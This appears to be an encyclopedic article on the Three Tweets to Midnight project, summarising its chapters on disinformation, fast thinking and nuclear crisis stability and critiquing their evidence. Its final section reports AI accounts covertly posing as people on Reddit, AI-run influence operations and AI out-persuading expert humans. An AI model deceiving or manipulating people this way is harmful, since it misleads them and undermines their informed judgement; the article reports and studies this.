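# Three Tweets to Midnight: social media, disinformation and the risk of nuclear war

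## The project, its authors and its central claim

Three Tweets to Midnight is a research project on whether social media and disinformation raise the risk of nuclear war. Three American institutions ran it from 2017 to 2020: the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, the Hoover Institution, and Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). Its main product is a ten-chapter book, also called *Three Tweets to Midnight*, which the Hoover Institution published in 2020. Harold Trinkunas, Herbert Lin and Benjamin Loehrke edited it. The book's fourteen authors examine what happens in a crisis between nuclear-armed states, such as the United States and Russia or India and Pakistan, when leaders and the public follow it on their phones, where true reports, rumours and deliberate lies arrive together.

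In the opening chapter, *Retweets to Midnight*, Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas make the central claim that "the present information ecosystem increasingly poses risks for crisis stability".

### The basic terms

An information ecosystem is all the sources, channels, producers and audiences of information in a society, and the relations between them. It includes newspapers, intelligence briefings and Facebook feeds.

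Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis would gain by using nuclear weapons first. It rests on deterrence, which means convincing a possible attacker that the harm from retaliation would outweigh any gain from the attack. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept enough weapons safe from surprise attack, for example on submarines, to destroy the other side afterwards, so striking first brought little advantage.

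Launch on warning, which means firing missiles after an attack is detected but before it lands, strains this arrangement. American land-based missiles sit in fixed silos, so a president who waits may lose them. A Russian missile needs about half an hour to reach the United States, and detection and consultation take up much of that time. In some scenarios the decision itself would take four minutes or less, according to the Stanley Foundation's *Three Tweets to Midnight*, the project's first paper.

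Misinformation is false information that people spread without intending to deceive, while disinformation is spread to deceive. A story can start as disinformation and become misinformation when someone who believes it passes it on. An influence operation is an organised effort, often by a state, to change what a foreign public or its leaders believe or do. It can use genuine leaked documents as well as disinformation. Writers use these terms differently, and the Stanley Foundation noted in the same paper that the field had no common definitions.

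### The North Korea crisis of 2017

The project grew out of the 2017 crisis over North Korea, which was testing long-range missiles while President Donald Trump answered its leader, Kim Jong Un, partly on Twitter. On 11 August Trump tweeted that military solutions were "fully in place, locked and loaded" should North Korea act unwisely, and that he hoped Kim would find another path. The book's last chapter, *What Can Be Done to Minimize the Effects of the Global Information Ecosystem*, by Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke, begins with this tweet.

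The White House press secretary said in June 2017 that the president's tweets were official statements, and the Justice Department took the same position in a court case that November. Officials in Pyongyang thus had reason to read a tweet as policy, even if no one else in the American government had reviewed it. Brian McKeon, a former acting undersecretary of defense for policy, raised the problem on 14 November at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on the president's authority to order a nuclear strike. He said the tweets no doubt caused confusion on the other side of the Pacific, and that he would be "very worried about a miscalculation" if they continued. Kim could, for example, have mistaken a boast for notice of an attack and fired before he lost his weapons, though the crisis passed without war.

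That summer, nearly three-quarters of Americans were concerned about a full-scale war with North Korea, and 63 per cent did not trust Trump to handle the situation, according to ABC News' *Distrust in Trump deepens North Korea concerns*. Political Wire's *American Fears of War Grow* (2017), dated 18 July, gives the first figure as 74 per cent. A month later, The Economist/YouGov (2017) asked 1,500 adults how worried they were that North Korea would attack the United States within six months, and 60 per cent were very or somewhat worried. In the same poll, 48 per cent called Trump's statements and tweets about retaliation inappropriate, while 29 per cent thought them appropriate.

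Trinkunas and colleagues misdate these polls to July 2018, when Trump had already met Kim in Singapore, although their endnote gives the right year. They also run the two questions together, so that the six-month limit in the August poll seems to apply to both. The correct dates matter for the argument because the July poll came before the "locked and loaded" tweet, which therefore cannot explain the fear recorded in that poll. Twitter was also only one of several channels for Trump's threats, and he spoke the words "fire and fury", which 44 per cent of the August sample took to mean nuclear weapons, aloud to reporters on 8 August.

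### From a conversation at Stanford to a book

The editors trace the project to an informal conversation at CISAC in mid-2017. When Jonathan Movroydis interviewed them for Hoover in 2020, Loehrke placed the conversation in spring 2017 and recalled that the question was whether a tweet could lead to nuclear war.

The Stanley Foundation, as the Stanley Center was then called, held a roundtable on the question at its annual Strategy for Peace Conference in October 2017. The 23 participants included specialists in nuclear weapons, political psychology and digital media, and eight of the 23 later wrote for the book. Loehrke told Movroydis that the discussion shifted the organisers' attention from a single misread tweet to the whole body of information that shapes a leader's outlook before and during a crisis. A briefing paper followed early in 2018. The organisers then commissioned working papers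 and discussed them with some forty experts at a second workshop, which the Hoover Institution hosted in September 2018. Those papers became the book, and Hoover offers every chapter free on its website.

The project's partners were the Stanley Center, a policy organisation founded in 1956 that works on climate change, nuclear weapons and mass violence; Hoover, a research institution at Stanford with a large library and its own press; and CISAC, a research centre within Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. Trinkunas, a political scientist who has written mostly on Latin America, was CISAC's deputy director. Lin, a physicist by training who works on cyber policy, held posts at both CISAC and Hoover. Loehrke ran the Stanley Center's nuclear policy programme.

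Three Tweets to Midnight acknowledges support for its publication from Hank J. Holland, the Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation, the Davies family, and Robert and Marion Oster. The editors separately say that the Lakeside Foundation and a Hoover fellows programme in the Osters' name provided funding and meeting space, and that the Carnegie Corporation of New York paid part of the cost of Lin's work. Some of these donors also endow posts at Hoover. Lin was the Hank J. Holland Fellow there, and Amy Zegart, the CISAC codirector whom the editors thank for her early ideas, was the Davies Family Senior Fellow.

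Political scientists and international relations specialists are the largest group among the fourteen contributors, judging by the biographies in the Hoover Institution's *About the Editors and Contributors*. The rest come from psychology, computing, media research and arms control.

| Chapter | Authors | Fields | What the chapter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jablanski and colleagues | International security, cyber policy, political science | States the claim and imagines the Cuban Missile Crisis with social media |
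| 2 | Rose McDermott | Political science and psychology | Explains why people accept stories that feel true |
| 3 | Paul Slovic, Herbert Lin | Psychology, cyber policy | Applies research on judgement to the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 4 | Mark Kumleben, Samuel Woolley | Philosophy of technology, media research | Describes how bots and targeted messages could disrupt the response to an emergency |
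| 5 | Kate Starbird | Human-computer interaction | Maps Twitter conversations about NATO and the place of pro-Russian accounts in them |
| 6 | Kelly Greenhill | International relations | Argues that rumour and propaganda can escalate a dispute, by design or by accident |
| 7 | Kristin Ven Bruusgaard, Jaclyn Kerr | Defence studies, internet politics | Examines how manipulated information alters crisis stability |
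| 8 | Jeffrey Lewis | Arms control | Traces cases in which officials came to believe false stories |
| 9 | Ben O'Loughlin | International relations and political communication | Doubts that social media persuades people better than older media did |
| 10 | Trinkunas and colleagues | Political science, cyber policy, nuclear policy | Draws conclusions and proposes reforms |

### The title and the Doomsday Clock

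The title plays on the Doomsday Clock, as Terrill explained in *The Stanley Foundation examines nuclear risk in a changing media ecosystem* when the roundtable first used the name. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded in 1945 by scientists from the atomic bomb project, has published the clock since 1947. Midnight stands for global catastrophe, and the magazine's Science and Security Board, of which Lin was a member, sets the hand each year. When the editors wrote their acknowledgements in 2019, the clock stood at two minutes to midnight, the closest since 1953, and they attributed the "three" in their title to creative licence.

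The hand has since moved closer to midnight. On 23 January 2020 the board set it at 100 seconds, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It Is Now 100 Seconds to Midnight* (2020) lists disinformation campaigns among the reasons, alongside nuclear weapons and climate change. On 27 January 2026 the board announced the present setting of 85 seconds, the closest ever, in the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). The website still showed that time with the Bulletin's *November 2026* issue. The clock expresses a panel's judgement about several dangers at once, so its movement is not evidence for the book's argument. The board's reasoning also differs from the book's. In 2020 the board called information warfare a "threat multiplier" because it weakens a society's ability to deal with nuclear weapons and climate change at all, whereas the book is about the hours and days in which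 a particular crisis might get out of hand.

### Rational leaders, misperception and the book's argument

Cold War theorists of deterrence mostly assumed that leaders were rational: they would weigh what they could gain from an attack against the harm they would suffer, and hold back if the harm was greater. This made the problem manageable, because a government could work out how to change an adversary's calculation. Jablanski and colleagues list the usual means: forces that can survive a first strike, promises to defend allies, and signals that make the threat of retaliation credible. Lin told Movroydis that most of this literature was written when research on non-rational judgement was only beginning.

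The political scientist Robert Jervis had raised a different objection long before social media existed. In work of the 1980s, including the article "War and Misperception" (1988), he argued that deterrence often fails because leaders misread each other's intentions and capabilities, or the likely consequences of a war. The effect of a threat depends on how the other side understands it. For example, one government may move troops as a warning, and the other may see preparations for an invasion. Leaders also misjudge how their own moves will look because they guess wrongly at what their opponents know. Even governments that reason well can end up at war if they start from false beliefs.

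Since misperception is so old a problem, the book's authors have to show that social media makes it worse. One might expect the opposite, because governments and publics can now find out far more about an adversary than they could in 1962. Jablanski and colleagues reply that the same abundance lets others manipulate what leaders and publics perceive, cheaply, quickly and on a large scale. Their case, with that of the later chapters, comes down to three steps that researchers can test separately:

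1. Social media pushes leaders towards fast thinking, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for quick, intuitive judgement, when a nuclear crisis calls for slow and effortful analysis. Experiments with social media users can test this, though a finding about ordinary users may not hold for a president surrounded by advisers.
2. Social media lets hostile actors reach an adversary's leaders and public cheaply. Researchers can measure what a campaign cost and how many people saw it. It is much harder to find out whether it changed what anyone believed or did.
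3. In a crisis, hasty judgement and hostile messages make escalation more likely. Evidence for this has to come from past crises and from simulations, since no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war.

Escalation does not follow automatically even if leaders think faster and hostile messages reach them. Jablanski and colleagues themselves write that confusion can lead to inaction as well as bad decisions, and a leader who cannot decide what to believe may wait.

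The organisers were more tentative at the start. They wrote that their briefing paper on the 2017 roundtable "raises more questions than it answers", and that it was unclear under which conditions, if any, the information ecosystem could distort a leader's view of reality. Terrill added that there were few cases from which to draw conclusions. The Stanley Foundation also discussed stabilising effects at length. It cited Bellingcat, a network of citizen investigators, for exposing falsehoods about Russia's part in the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. The book's opening chapter instead presents Bellingcat as a potentially destabilising group that might have published pictures of the Soviet missiles in Cuba before President Kennedy was ready to act.

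By 2020 the list of questions had become a thesis. The commissioned papers had added psychology, Twitter data and episodes from arms control, but no nuclear crisis in which anyone could trace all three steps. The Hoover Institution says flatly on its website that social media promotes fast thinking. Trinkunas and colleagues are more cautious in the last chapter, where they call the information ecosystem a "potentially important threat" to crisis stability. The first question on their agenda for further research is whether social media encourages fast thinking at all, on which they had found some initial evidence and very few academic studies.

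## Fast thinking in nuclear decisions, and proposals to slow them down

Fast, intuitive thinking takes little effort and works well in daily life, where experience has trained it. In *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, Slovic and Lin (2020) argue that it may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons, because the stakes are enormous and hardly anyone has relevant experience. They add that slow, analytical thinking can also go wrong, because attitudes people don't notice in themselves can bias even a careful analysis.

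### How people weigh large numbers of deaths

According to Slovic and Lin, people's concern does not rise in proportion to the number of lives at risk, as it should if every life has the same value. The first life at risk moves people most and each further life adds less, a pattern psychologists call psychic numbing. Sometimes concern shrinks as the number grows, which they call compassion collapse. Slovic had described both patterns in *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), an article on indifference to genocide.

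A square-root curve can illustrate numbing, although nobody has measured a president's feelings and the real curve may have another shape. If the felt weight of a number of lives is its square root, ten thousand lives weigh 100 and a million weigh 1,000, so a hundred times as many lives feel only ten times as heavy. The 88th life adds about a nineteenth of what the first one added.

Numbing matters in war because the law forbids attacks that would kill an excessive number of civilians for the military advantage gained, and someone has to judge what is excessive. A numbed planner may approve millions of deaths in good conscience. Slovic and Lin take an example from Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner. Between 1955 and 1961, the expected death toll of the American war plan rose from about 15 million to more than 200 million as hydrogen bombs replaced atomic bombs. Ellsberg found that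 nobody had concluded that so many more people needed to die. But military staffs drew up these plans over years, with plenty of calculation, so the example shows that numbing can persist even when people think slowly.

Researchers who repeated the original experiments have had mixed results. In 1997 Slovic and three colleagues found that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues repeated two of the 1997 studies in five rounds with 4,799 participants (*Numbing or sensitization?*, 2021). Two rounds confirmed this numbing, and three found the opposite, a preference for saving the smaller share.

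Studies of charity have also cast doubt on related effects. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports two experiments in which changing the number of people in need had no significant effect on readers' feelings or their willingness to donate. *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, studied why donors favour an identified victim over a statistic, but Maier and colleagues found no such preference when they repeated that work in 2024. Charity may in any case be a poor guide to nuclear decisions. A meta-analysis, *Helping one or helping many?* (2019), links the effect of group size partly to how much difference people think their help will make. A donor may feel that ten dollars will make little difference to a million victims, but a president who orders a nuclear strike has no reason to doubt its impact.

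The latest evidence favours Slovic and Lin. Dan Campbell-Meiklejohn and Jo Cutler scanned the brains of British volunteers while they read 200 headlines about real threats to life (Harris, *University of Sussex neuroscientists reveal limits of human compassion for global crises*, 2026). Brain activity broadly fell as the number of people at risk rose, but it increased with the amount of money at risk in a prize draw. However, the volunteers only read the headlines and had no decisions to make.

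### Enemies, priorities and imperatives

Mass killing draws on anger and hatred as well as numbness. Slovic and Lin describe how governments make killing easier by presenting an enemy as less than human. One American poster of the Second World War showed Uncle Sam holding a caricatured Japanese man in one hand and a giant mosquito labelled "malaria" in the other, and urged the public to help eliminate both. In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings. Slovic and Lin suggest that dehumanisation may explain this approval, but many people wanted the war to end, and an approval figure does not distinguish between the two motives.

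Leaders also have to weigh goals that have no common unit, such as national security and the lives of enemy civilians. Slovic's research suggests that they often avoid the comparison and decide solely by the goal that is easiest to defend, usually security. He calls this the prominence effect. In 2013, when the war in Syria had killed eighty thousand people, President Obama acknowledged the humanitarian interest but said that his bottom line was American security. Leaders making a nuclear decision might overlook enemy civilians in the same way, without consciously deciding that those lives did not matter.

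The political scientist Michael Mazarr describes a similar narrowing in what he calls imperative-driven decisions. An imperative is a call to action that feels so obviously right that further analysis seems unnecessary. One example, from before the United States escalated in Vietnam, was "We have to stop the spread of communism in Southeast Asia." Leaders acting on an imperative do not properly compare alternatives, and they discourage colleagues from raising risks. Slovic and Lin connect this to social media because a tweet can fit an imperative but hardly any of the objections to it.

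### Would Americans approve of a nuclear strike?

As evidence about the public, Slovic and Lin cite a survey experiment, Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). It asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran and gave them a choice modelled on President Truman's in 1945. The United States could continue a ground offensive in which about 20,000 American soldiers would die, or bomb an Iranian city to end the war. Depending on the version of the survey, the bombing was a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, or a conventional attack that would kill 100,000.

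Slovic and Lin report that almost 60 per cent put American troops and war aims first, even if millions of foreigners would die. Almost half of the respondents preferred the strike that would kill 2 million to the ground offensive, but 59 per cent said they would approve of it if the president had ordered it, according to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*. War on the Rocks likewise reports that at least 59 per cent backed the president on each of the three attacks, including people who would have chosen differently. Approval can express loyalty to a president at war, or trust that he knows more, rather than a preference for the strike. It still supports Slovic and Lin's conclusion that public opinion would probably not restrain a president. Sagan told Stanford University (2017) that the principle of sparing civilians has only "shallow" public support.

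Approval was about as high for 2 million deaths as for 100,000. Numbing can explain only part of this, because on the square-root curve 2 million deaths still weigh about four and a half times as much as 100,000. Some respondents must have had other reasons, such as wanting to protect the soldiers no matter how many people died.

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues (2026) gave the same scenario to 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024 and varied the number of soldiers at risk. When the scenario gave no figure for troop losses, about one respondent in seven preferred a nuclear strike. With 40,000 soldiers at risk, half preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 36 per cent preferred the one that would kill 2 million. In a direct test of the numbing curve, a strike that cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero drew more support than one that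 cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although each saved 8,000 soldiers. The square-root curve gives the same order, assigning a weight of 89 to the first saving and 32 to the second.

Later in the survey, all respondents saw both nuclear strikes alongside the ground war. Among those who had first seen only the larger strike, total support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent, because the smaller strike now looked less bad beside the larger one. Among those who had first seen the smaller strike, total support hardly changed. Advisers could influence a leader's choice, deliberately or not, by which options they present together.

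About 70 per cent of all answers still favoured the ground war. The respondents were also paid volunteers. They read that a nuclear strike would end American losses, whereas a president in a crisis with Russia would have to expect nuclear retaliation.

### Why a plausible story passes for true

Before leaders can weigh a response, they have to decide what has happened. McDermott (2020) argues in *Psychological Underpinnings of Post-truth in Political Beliefs* that people first treat a claim as true in order to understand it, and only afterwards, with effort, compare it with what else they know. Many never make this comparison, especially if the claim is too vague to test.

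McDermott adopts five tests for judging a claim from the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues: whether it fits what people already believe, whether it is coherent, whether its source is credible, whether others believe it, and whether there is evidence for it. People can apply each test by research or by intuition, and a simple, familiar story passes more easily when they rely on intuition. Suppose a false report spreads that an enemy has moved its missiles out of their bases. It fits what a leader already suspects, it makes sense, and after ten posts it seems to have ten sources, although nine of them copied the first.

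McDermott sees no reason why leaders should be immune. She adds that they may trust their own reading of social media because they know it from private life, though they would never trust themselves to interpret complex statistics. Her example of a leader who acted on false beliefs is President George W. Bush, who invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. The invasion came before Facebook and Twitter, and much of the false information came from intelligence agencies, which shows that official vetting can fail too.

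### The missing link between social media and a leader's judgement

The book's argument begins by linking social media to fast thinking, a link that Slovic and Lin infer from the nature of the medium. Messages are short and simple, images and video displace text, and people look at their feeds for hours a day because the brain rewards them for it. Slovic and Lin conclude that users probably process the content by fast thinking, and that leaders are "just as likely" as anyone else to do so.

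They cite a review of neuroscience for the reward, but no experiment for the conclusion. Someone may skim a post and still think hard about a decision an hour later. Showing that leaders who tweet a lot are impulsive would not be enough, because impulsive people may be more drawn to Twitter. A proper test would randomly assign people to follow a simulated crisis through a feed or through written briefings, give both groups the same facts, and compare their decisions. Former officials would make better subjects than online volunteers.

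Trinkunas and colleagues add a further reason for doubt, which is that some research suggests people reflect more when the stakes are high and the matter affects them personally. Stress and a deadline of minutes could cancel this effect. When Slovic and McDermott returned to nuclear decisions in 2026, they tested troop losses, sets of options and differences of personality, but not social media, so their experiments add nothing to what was known in 2020 about its influence on these decisions. McDermott's mechanism seems the more likely danger. A president with a few minutes to answer a missile warning would probably not be reading social media, but could already have formed a false picture of the enemy from it.

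Social media might also affect the people who carry out a launch order. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of the Strategic Air Command, thought that national cohesion might depend on keeping crews from learning of any debate about using nuclear weapons. Slovic and Lin point out that crews now carry phones. An adversary could try to spread doubt among them, and deterrence would suffer if the adversary expected crews to refuse an order. During a crisis, however, a hesitant crew makes a rash launch less likely.

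### More time to decide

Some of the book's remedies would make sense even if social media had no effect on judgement. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, called in 2016 for scrapping the United States' silo-based missiles. Trinkunas and colleagues offer three ways to give a president more time to decide whether to launch them. The United States could drop the requirement to be able to launch on warning, retire the missiles in silos, or move them to mobile launchers. A president could then wait out an attack and retaliate with what survived, above all the missiles on submarines.

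These proposals could weaken deterrence. An enemy who wants to disarm the United States must now aim at some 400 missiles in hardened silos, and must fear that they will be launched before its warheads arrive. A promise to wait would remove that fear. Retiring the missiles would leave the enemy only a few bomber and submarine bases to target, plus the submarines at sea. Supporters can reply that those submarines alone could devastate any attacker. The dispute therefore depends on how long submarines can stay hidden, and Trinkunas and colleagues themselves warn that artificial intelligence and ubiquitous sensors may eventually reveal both submarines and mobile launchers.

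Extra warning time would not slow down a president who is considering a first strike, as Trump might have done against North Korea in 2017, because that president is not responding to an incoming missile. Deliberation does not ensure restraint either. Slovic and Lin recommend exercises like Proud Prophet, a June 1983 war game in which the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff took part, using real war plans. It lasted a couple of weeks and still ended in a global nuclear exchange, although the Reagan administration's language became markedly less bellicose afterwards.

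In 2026 the United States still has its land-based missiles in silos and keeps the option of launching them on warning. The Air Force is developing their replacement, Sentinel, which is also designed for silos.

### The consent of a second official

As of 2026, no law requires an American president to get anyone else's consent before ordering a nuclear strike. Lin proposed a two-person rule in November 2016. A year later, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman developed a version involving two officials besides the president. As Trinkunas and colleagues describe it, before a strike the secretary of defense would certify that the order was a valid military necessity, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal.

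The case for such a rule is that people differ in how readily they would use nuclear weapons. Slovic and colleagues counted how many of eight punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty, each respondent held. Respondents with five or more were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those with one or none. In June 2026, Slovic and colleagues called for shared authority, guaranteed time for consultation and dissent, and a real non-nuclear choice on every list of options given to a president.

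A second judgement helps most if it is independent. Suppose each of two people has a one-in-ten chance of approving a mistaken strike. If their errors are unrelated, both will approve it one time in a hundred. If they have heard the same briefing and seen the same misleading options, the chance that both approve it may stay close to one in ten. Cabinet members also depend on the president for their jobs, and the president could dismiss one who refused and turn to a more willing deputy.

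Deterrence is the harder problem because, as Slovic and Lin say, it depends on the certainty of a response, and an enemy might hope that one of the officials would refuse, be dead or be out of reach. They concede that a second person is harder to include unless the president first gains more time. Restricting the rule to first strikes would keep retaliation quick, but allies such as South Korea rely partly on the possibility that the United States would use nuclear weapons first to defend them. They might see any veto in Washington as weakening the US commitment to defend them.

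### Information teams beside senior leaders

The remaining proposal deals with social media directly. Intelligence agencies check information before it reaches a president, but a post on a phone, or a visitor who has read one, can bypass them just before a decision. Trinkunas and colleagues would therefore place small teams beside senior leaders to explain on the spot where a story came from and how far to trust it. Team members would know the methods of information warfare and the psychology that makes them work. Shielding the whole public would be harder, because in a democracy such efforts soon lead to charges of partisanship.

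Such a team would do little to weaken deterrence, provided that nobody had to wait for its verdict before answering an attack. But it would have considerable influence over what a leader believes. If the way options are arranged can shift a choice, as in the Iran experiments, so can the team's decisions about which reports to call doubtful. The team would also need a leader who is willing to listen, and McDermott's account suggests that the leaders who most need its help may not be. A president who is comfortable with social media may see no need for help in interpreting it, and can keep using a private phone when the team is absent.

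## Manipulating publics and leaders, from bots to AI

Three Tweets to Midnight next argues that hostile actors can reach an adversary's leaders and public cheaply. Trinkunas and colleagues say an influence operation can cost millions of dollars, rather than tens or hundreds of millions, because the main platforms are largely free to use. Great powers have also avoided answering such operations with military force, so an attacker risks little. The contributors disagree, however, about whether the messages change many minds.

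### How bots create false popularity

*Gaming Communication on the Global Stage* (Kumleben and Woolley, 2020) examines computational propaganda, the use of automation, algorithms and large data sets on social media to manipulate opinion. Its basic tool is the political bot, a program that runs a social media account and poses as a person.

A campaign can combine several kinds of bot. Suppose a government wants to spread a rumour that a neighbour's president has fled the capital. A sockpuppet account, which a human and a program run together, starts the conversation. Approval bots like and comment on the post to make it look credible, and amplifier bots repost it. Spam bots post floods of irrelevant messages under the hashtag people use to find news, as the Assad government's bots did during the war in Syria. Troll bots threaten journalists who deny the rumour. Some accounts may be sleepers,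 which their owners left idle for a long time so that their history would make them look genuine.

Kumleben and Woolley report that as many as 15 per cent of Twitter's 335 million users in 2018 may have been bots. Many bots do harmless jobs such as posting weather reports, so the figure does not measure how many spread propaganda. But bots post much faster than people, and anyone can hire a network of them.

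Bots can make a position look more popular than it is, which Woolley calls "manufacturing consensus". If 2,000 citizens post about a border clash and split evenly over whether to retaliate, 1,000 bots calling for retaliation make it look as though two-thirds are in favour. Citizens may then join the apparent majority. Journalists and officials who use social media to judge public opinion get a false impression even if no citizen has changed sides.

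Officials seem to respond to what they believe the public wants. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British parliamentarians and with British and American government employees. Those who read that the public favoured a nuclear response to an Iranian chemical attack were more likely to endorse one. When the scenario was retaliation for a North Korean nuclear strike, the same information swayed British government employees but had no significant effect on American ones. The experimenters presented public support as a fact, but an official who sees a surge of angry posts can also consult an opinion poll.

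### The Hawaii alert and the Corbyn advertisements

On 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency mistakenly sent residents a phone alert warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Representative Tulsi Gabbard quickly tweeted that it was a false alarm. Governor David Ige knew this within two minutes, but he had forgotten his Twitter password and took fifteen minutes to get into his account. The agency took 38 minutes to fully correct the alert, longer than a Russian missile would take to reach the United States.

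Kumleben and Woolley use Hawaii's accidental false alert to imagine a deliberate attack. North Korean hackers could set off a similar alarm, then flood social media with frightening posts to prolong the panic and make other cyberattacks more damaging. A government that expected such a panic might give way more easily in a standoff. An attacker could instead use false alarms to teach people to ignore real warnings. When officials in Connecticut mistakenly ordered an evacuation of the state in 2005, almost nobody left. In 2017, American forces in Korea reportedly received fake evacuation orders by text message and Facebook. Kumleben and Woolley take this as a sign that North Korea understands the method, but they give no evidence of who sent the orders.

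The Hawaii case shows that a false warning can last long enough to matter. It is poor evidence that social media was to blame, because the false report came through an official channel and Twitter carried some of the first corrections. The warning misled the governor for at most a couple of minutes.

The other case concerns Jeremy Corbyn, who led Britain's Labour Party in the 2017 general election. Senior campaign staff thought the left-wing messages he favoured were ineffective. They reportedly bought Facebook advertisements with those messages and aimed them at Corbyn and his close aides, so that they would think the campaign was following his instructions. Tom Baldwin, a former Labour director of communications, put the cost at about £5,000. The staff could then spend the rest of the money as they liked.

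Kumleben and Woolley call this the first solid evidence that anyone has aimed social media advertisements at a decision maker, and they think a foreign state could easily do the same. The staff, however, had the advantage of knowing exactly what Corbyn wanted to see, and they were trying to keep him content, which is easier than changing his mind. A foreign service that wanted a leader to expect an attack would have to overcome the leader's own intelligence briefings.

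Kumleben and Woolley reply that some leaders distrust those briefings. They worry most about a populist who treats social media as the voice of the people during a dispute over, say, Kashmir. They also point to a Pakistani defence minister who answered a fake news story with a nuclear threat on Twitter. In a more reassuring example, the Chinese government censored social media users who called for war with the Philippines over the South China Sea. A government without that control over its platforms would have to resist the pressure in other ways.

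### Pro-Russian accounts in the debate about NATO

Kate Starbird's chapter has the book's largest dataset on an influence operation. She collected 1,353,620 tweets about NATO, three-quarters of them retweets, from 513,285 accounts. According to Jablanski and colleagues, she sorted the accounts into five clusters by their characteristics and narratives. One contained NATO's own accounts and other verified accounts that posted favourably about the alliance. Others included mainstream media, an international left that opposed NATO, and supporters of Trump and the alt-right.

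Pro-Russian accounts, some of them official, mixed with both the left-wing and pro-Trump clusters and amplified their content. The two clusters were both hostile to NATO but agreed on little else. The pro-Russian accounts could therefore draw on opinions that Americans and Europeans already held. In *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (2019), Starbird, Arif and Wilson described such operations as a kind of collaboration within online crowds, many of whose members do not know they are taking part.

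Trinkunas and colleagues say that these efforts are already shaping conversations about NATO and could weaken support for it. The second claim goes further than the data. The appendices that the Hoover Institution lists for the chapter cover what people posted: the most common links, the words in profiles and tweets, and the share of retweets that passed from one cluster to another. To find out whether Russian accounts turned anyone against NATO, a researcher would have to survey the same people before and after they saw the posts, and compare them with people who had not seen them. Left-wing opposition to NATO is also decades older than Twitter, so a left-wing user who retweeted a Russian account may already have agreed with it.

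### O'Loughlin's dissent

O'Loughlin (2020), in *The Impact of the Information Ecosystem on Public Opinion during Nuclear Crises*, doubts that such campaigns change opinion much. People interpret a crisis through what he calls identity narratives, long-held stories about what their own country and others are like and how they behave. Families and communities pass these stories on, mostly offline, and a message from outside is unlikely to dislodge them. Social media may have made extreme and divided opinion visible without creating it. Americans also disagreed intensely about nuclear weapons in the early Cold War, but they argued face to face and left no searchable record.

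O'Loughlin's strongest evidence is a review by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman of 49 field experiments on American election campaigns, which found that contact with voters had, on average, no effect on which candidate they chose. He acknowledges that some voters could have moved in opposite directions, leaving the average at zero. He adds that people tend to think propaganda works on everyone except themselves. If so, a government may overestimate the effect of enemy propaganda on its public and tighten control over the media in response.

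Elections are an imperfect guide to nuclear crises. Most American voters already know which party they prefer when a campaign reaches them, but people in a crisis want to know what has just happened and have no settled view of it. Identity narratives may also help a false report spread. An Indian who has long believed that Pakistan sponsors terrorism can believe a false report of a new attack without changing his mind. O'Loughlin accepts that media influence which issues people think about, and that platforms which profit from outrage could make identity matter more. His argument is therefore stronger against the claim that social media changes people's minds than against the claim that it can rouse them. In a 2017 post, *Nuclear Policy Remains a Strategic Decision, Despite Tactical Tail-Twisting on Twitter*, he argued that Twitter can also help by reinforcing the narratives that lead to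 nuclear agreements, as it had with the Iran deal.

Arguments can also change some people's opinions about using nuclear weapons. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that Americans' support for nuclear use fell significantly when they read that such use could make later strikes by other states more likely. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects. According to the researchers, a message works best if it is new to people, seems relevant and survives counterarguments.

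### What AI has changed

The book says little about artificial intelligence. It touches on deepfakes and customised messages, and Kumleben and Woolley mention that advances in AI help propagandists amplify some ideas and suppress information about others. Apart from that, AI appears mainly as a way to locate hidden missiles. The bots described in the book could repeat a message but not defend it, so a sockpuppet account needed a person for any real conversation.

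A language model can now do that person's job. Without telling users, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions. The experiment ended amid protests over its ethics. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the accounts' persuasive tactics. Covert influence operations now reportedly also use AI for two-way conversations. Synthetic video instead offers apparent proof of an event, as deepfakes did during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

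*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of AI persuasion, from four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table gives the average shift in agreement compared with that group.

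| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Even so, 48 per cent of participants who initially opposed the proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, the AI was about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children from a £1 bonus.

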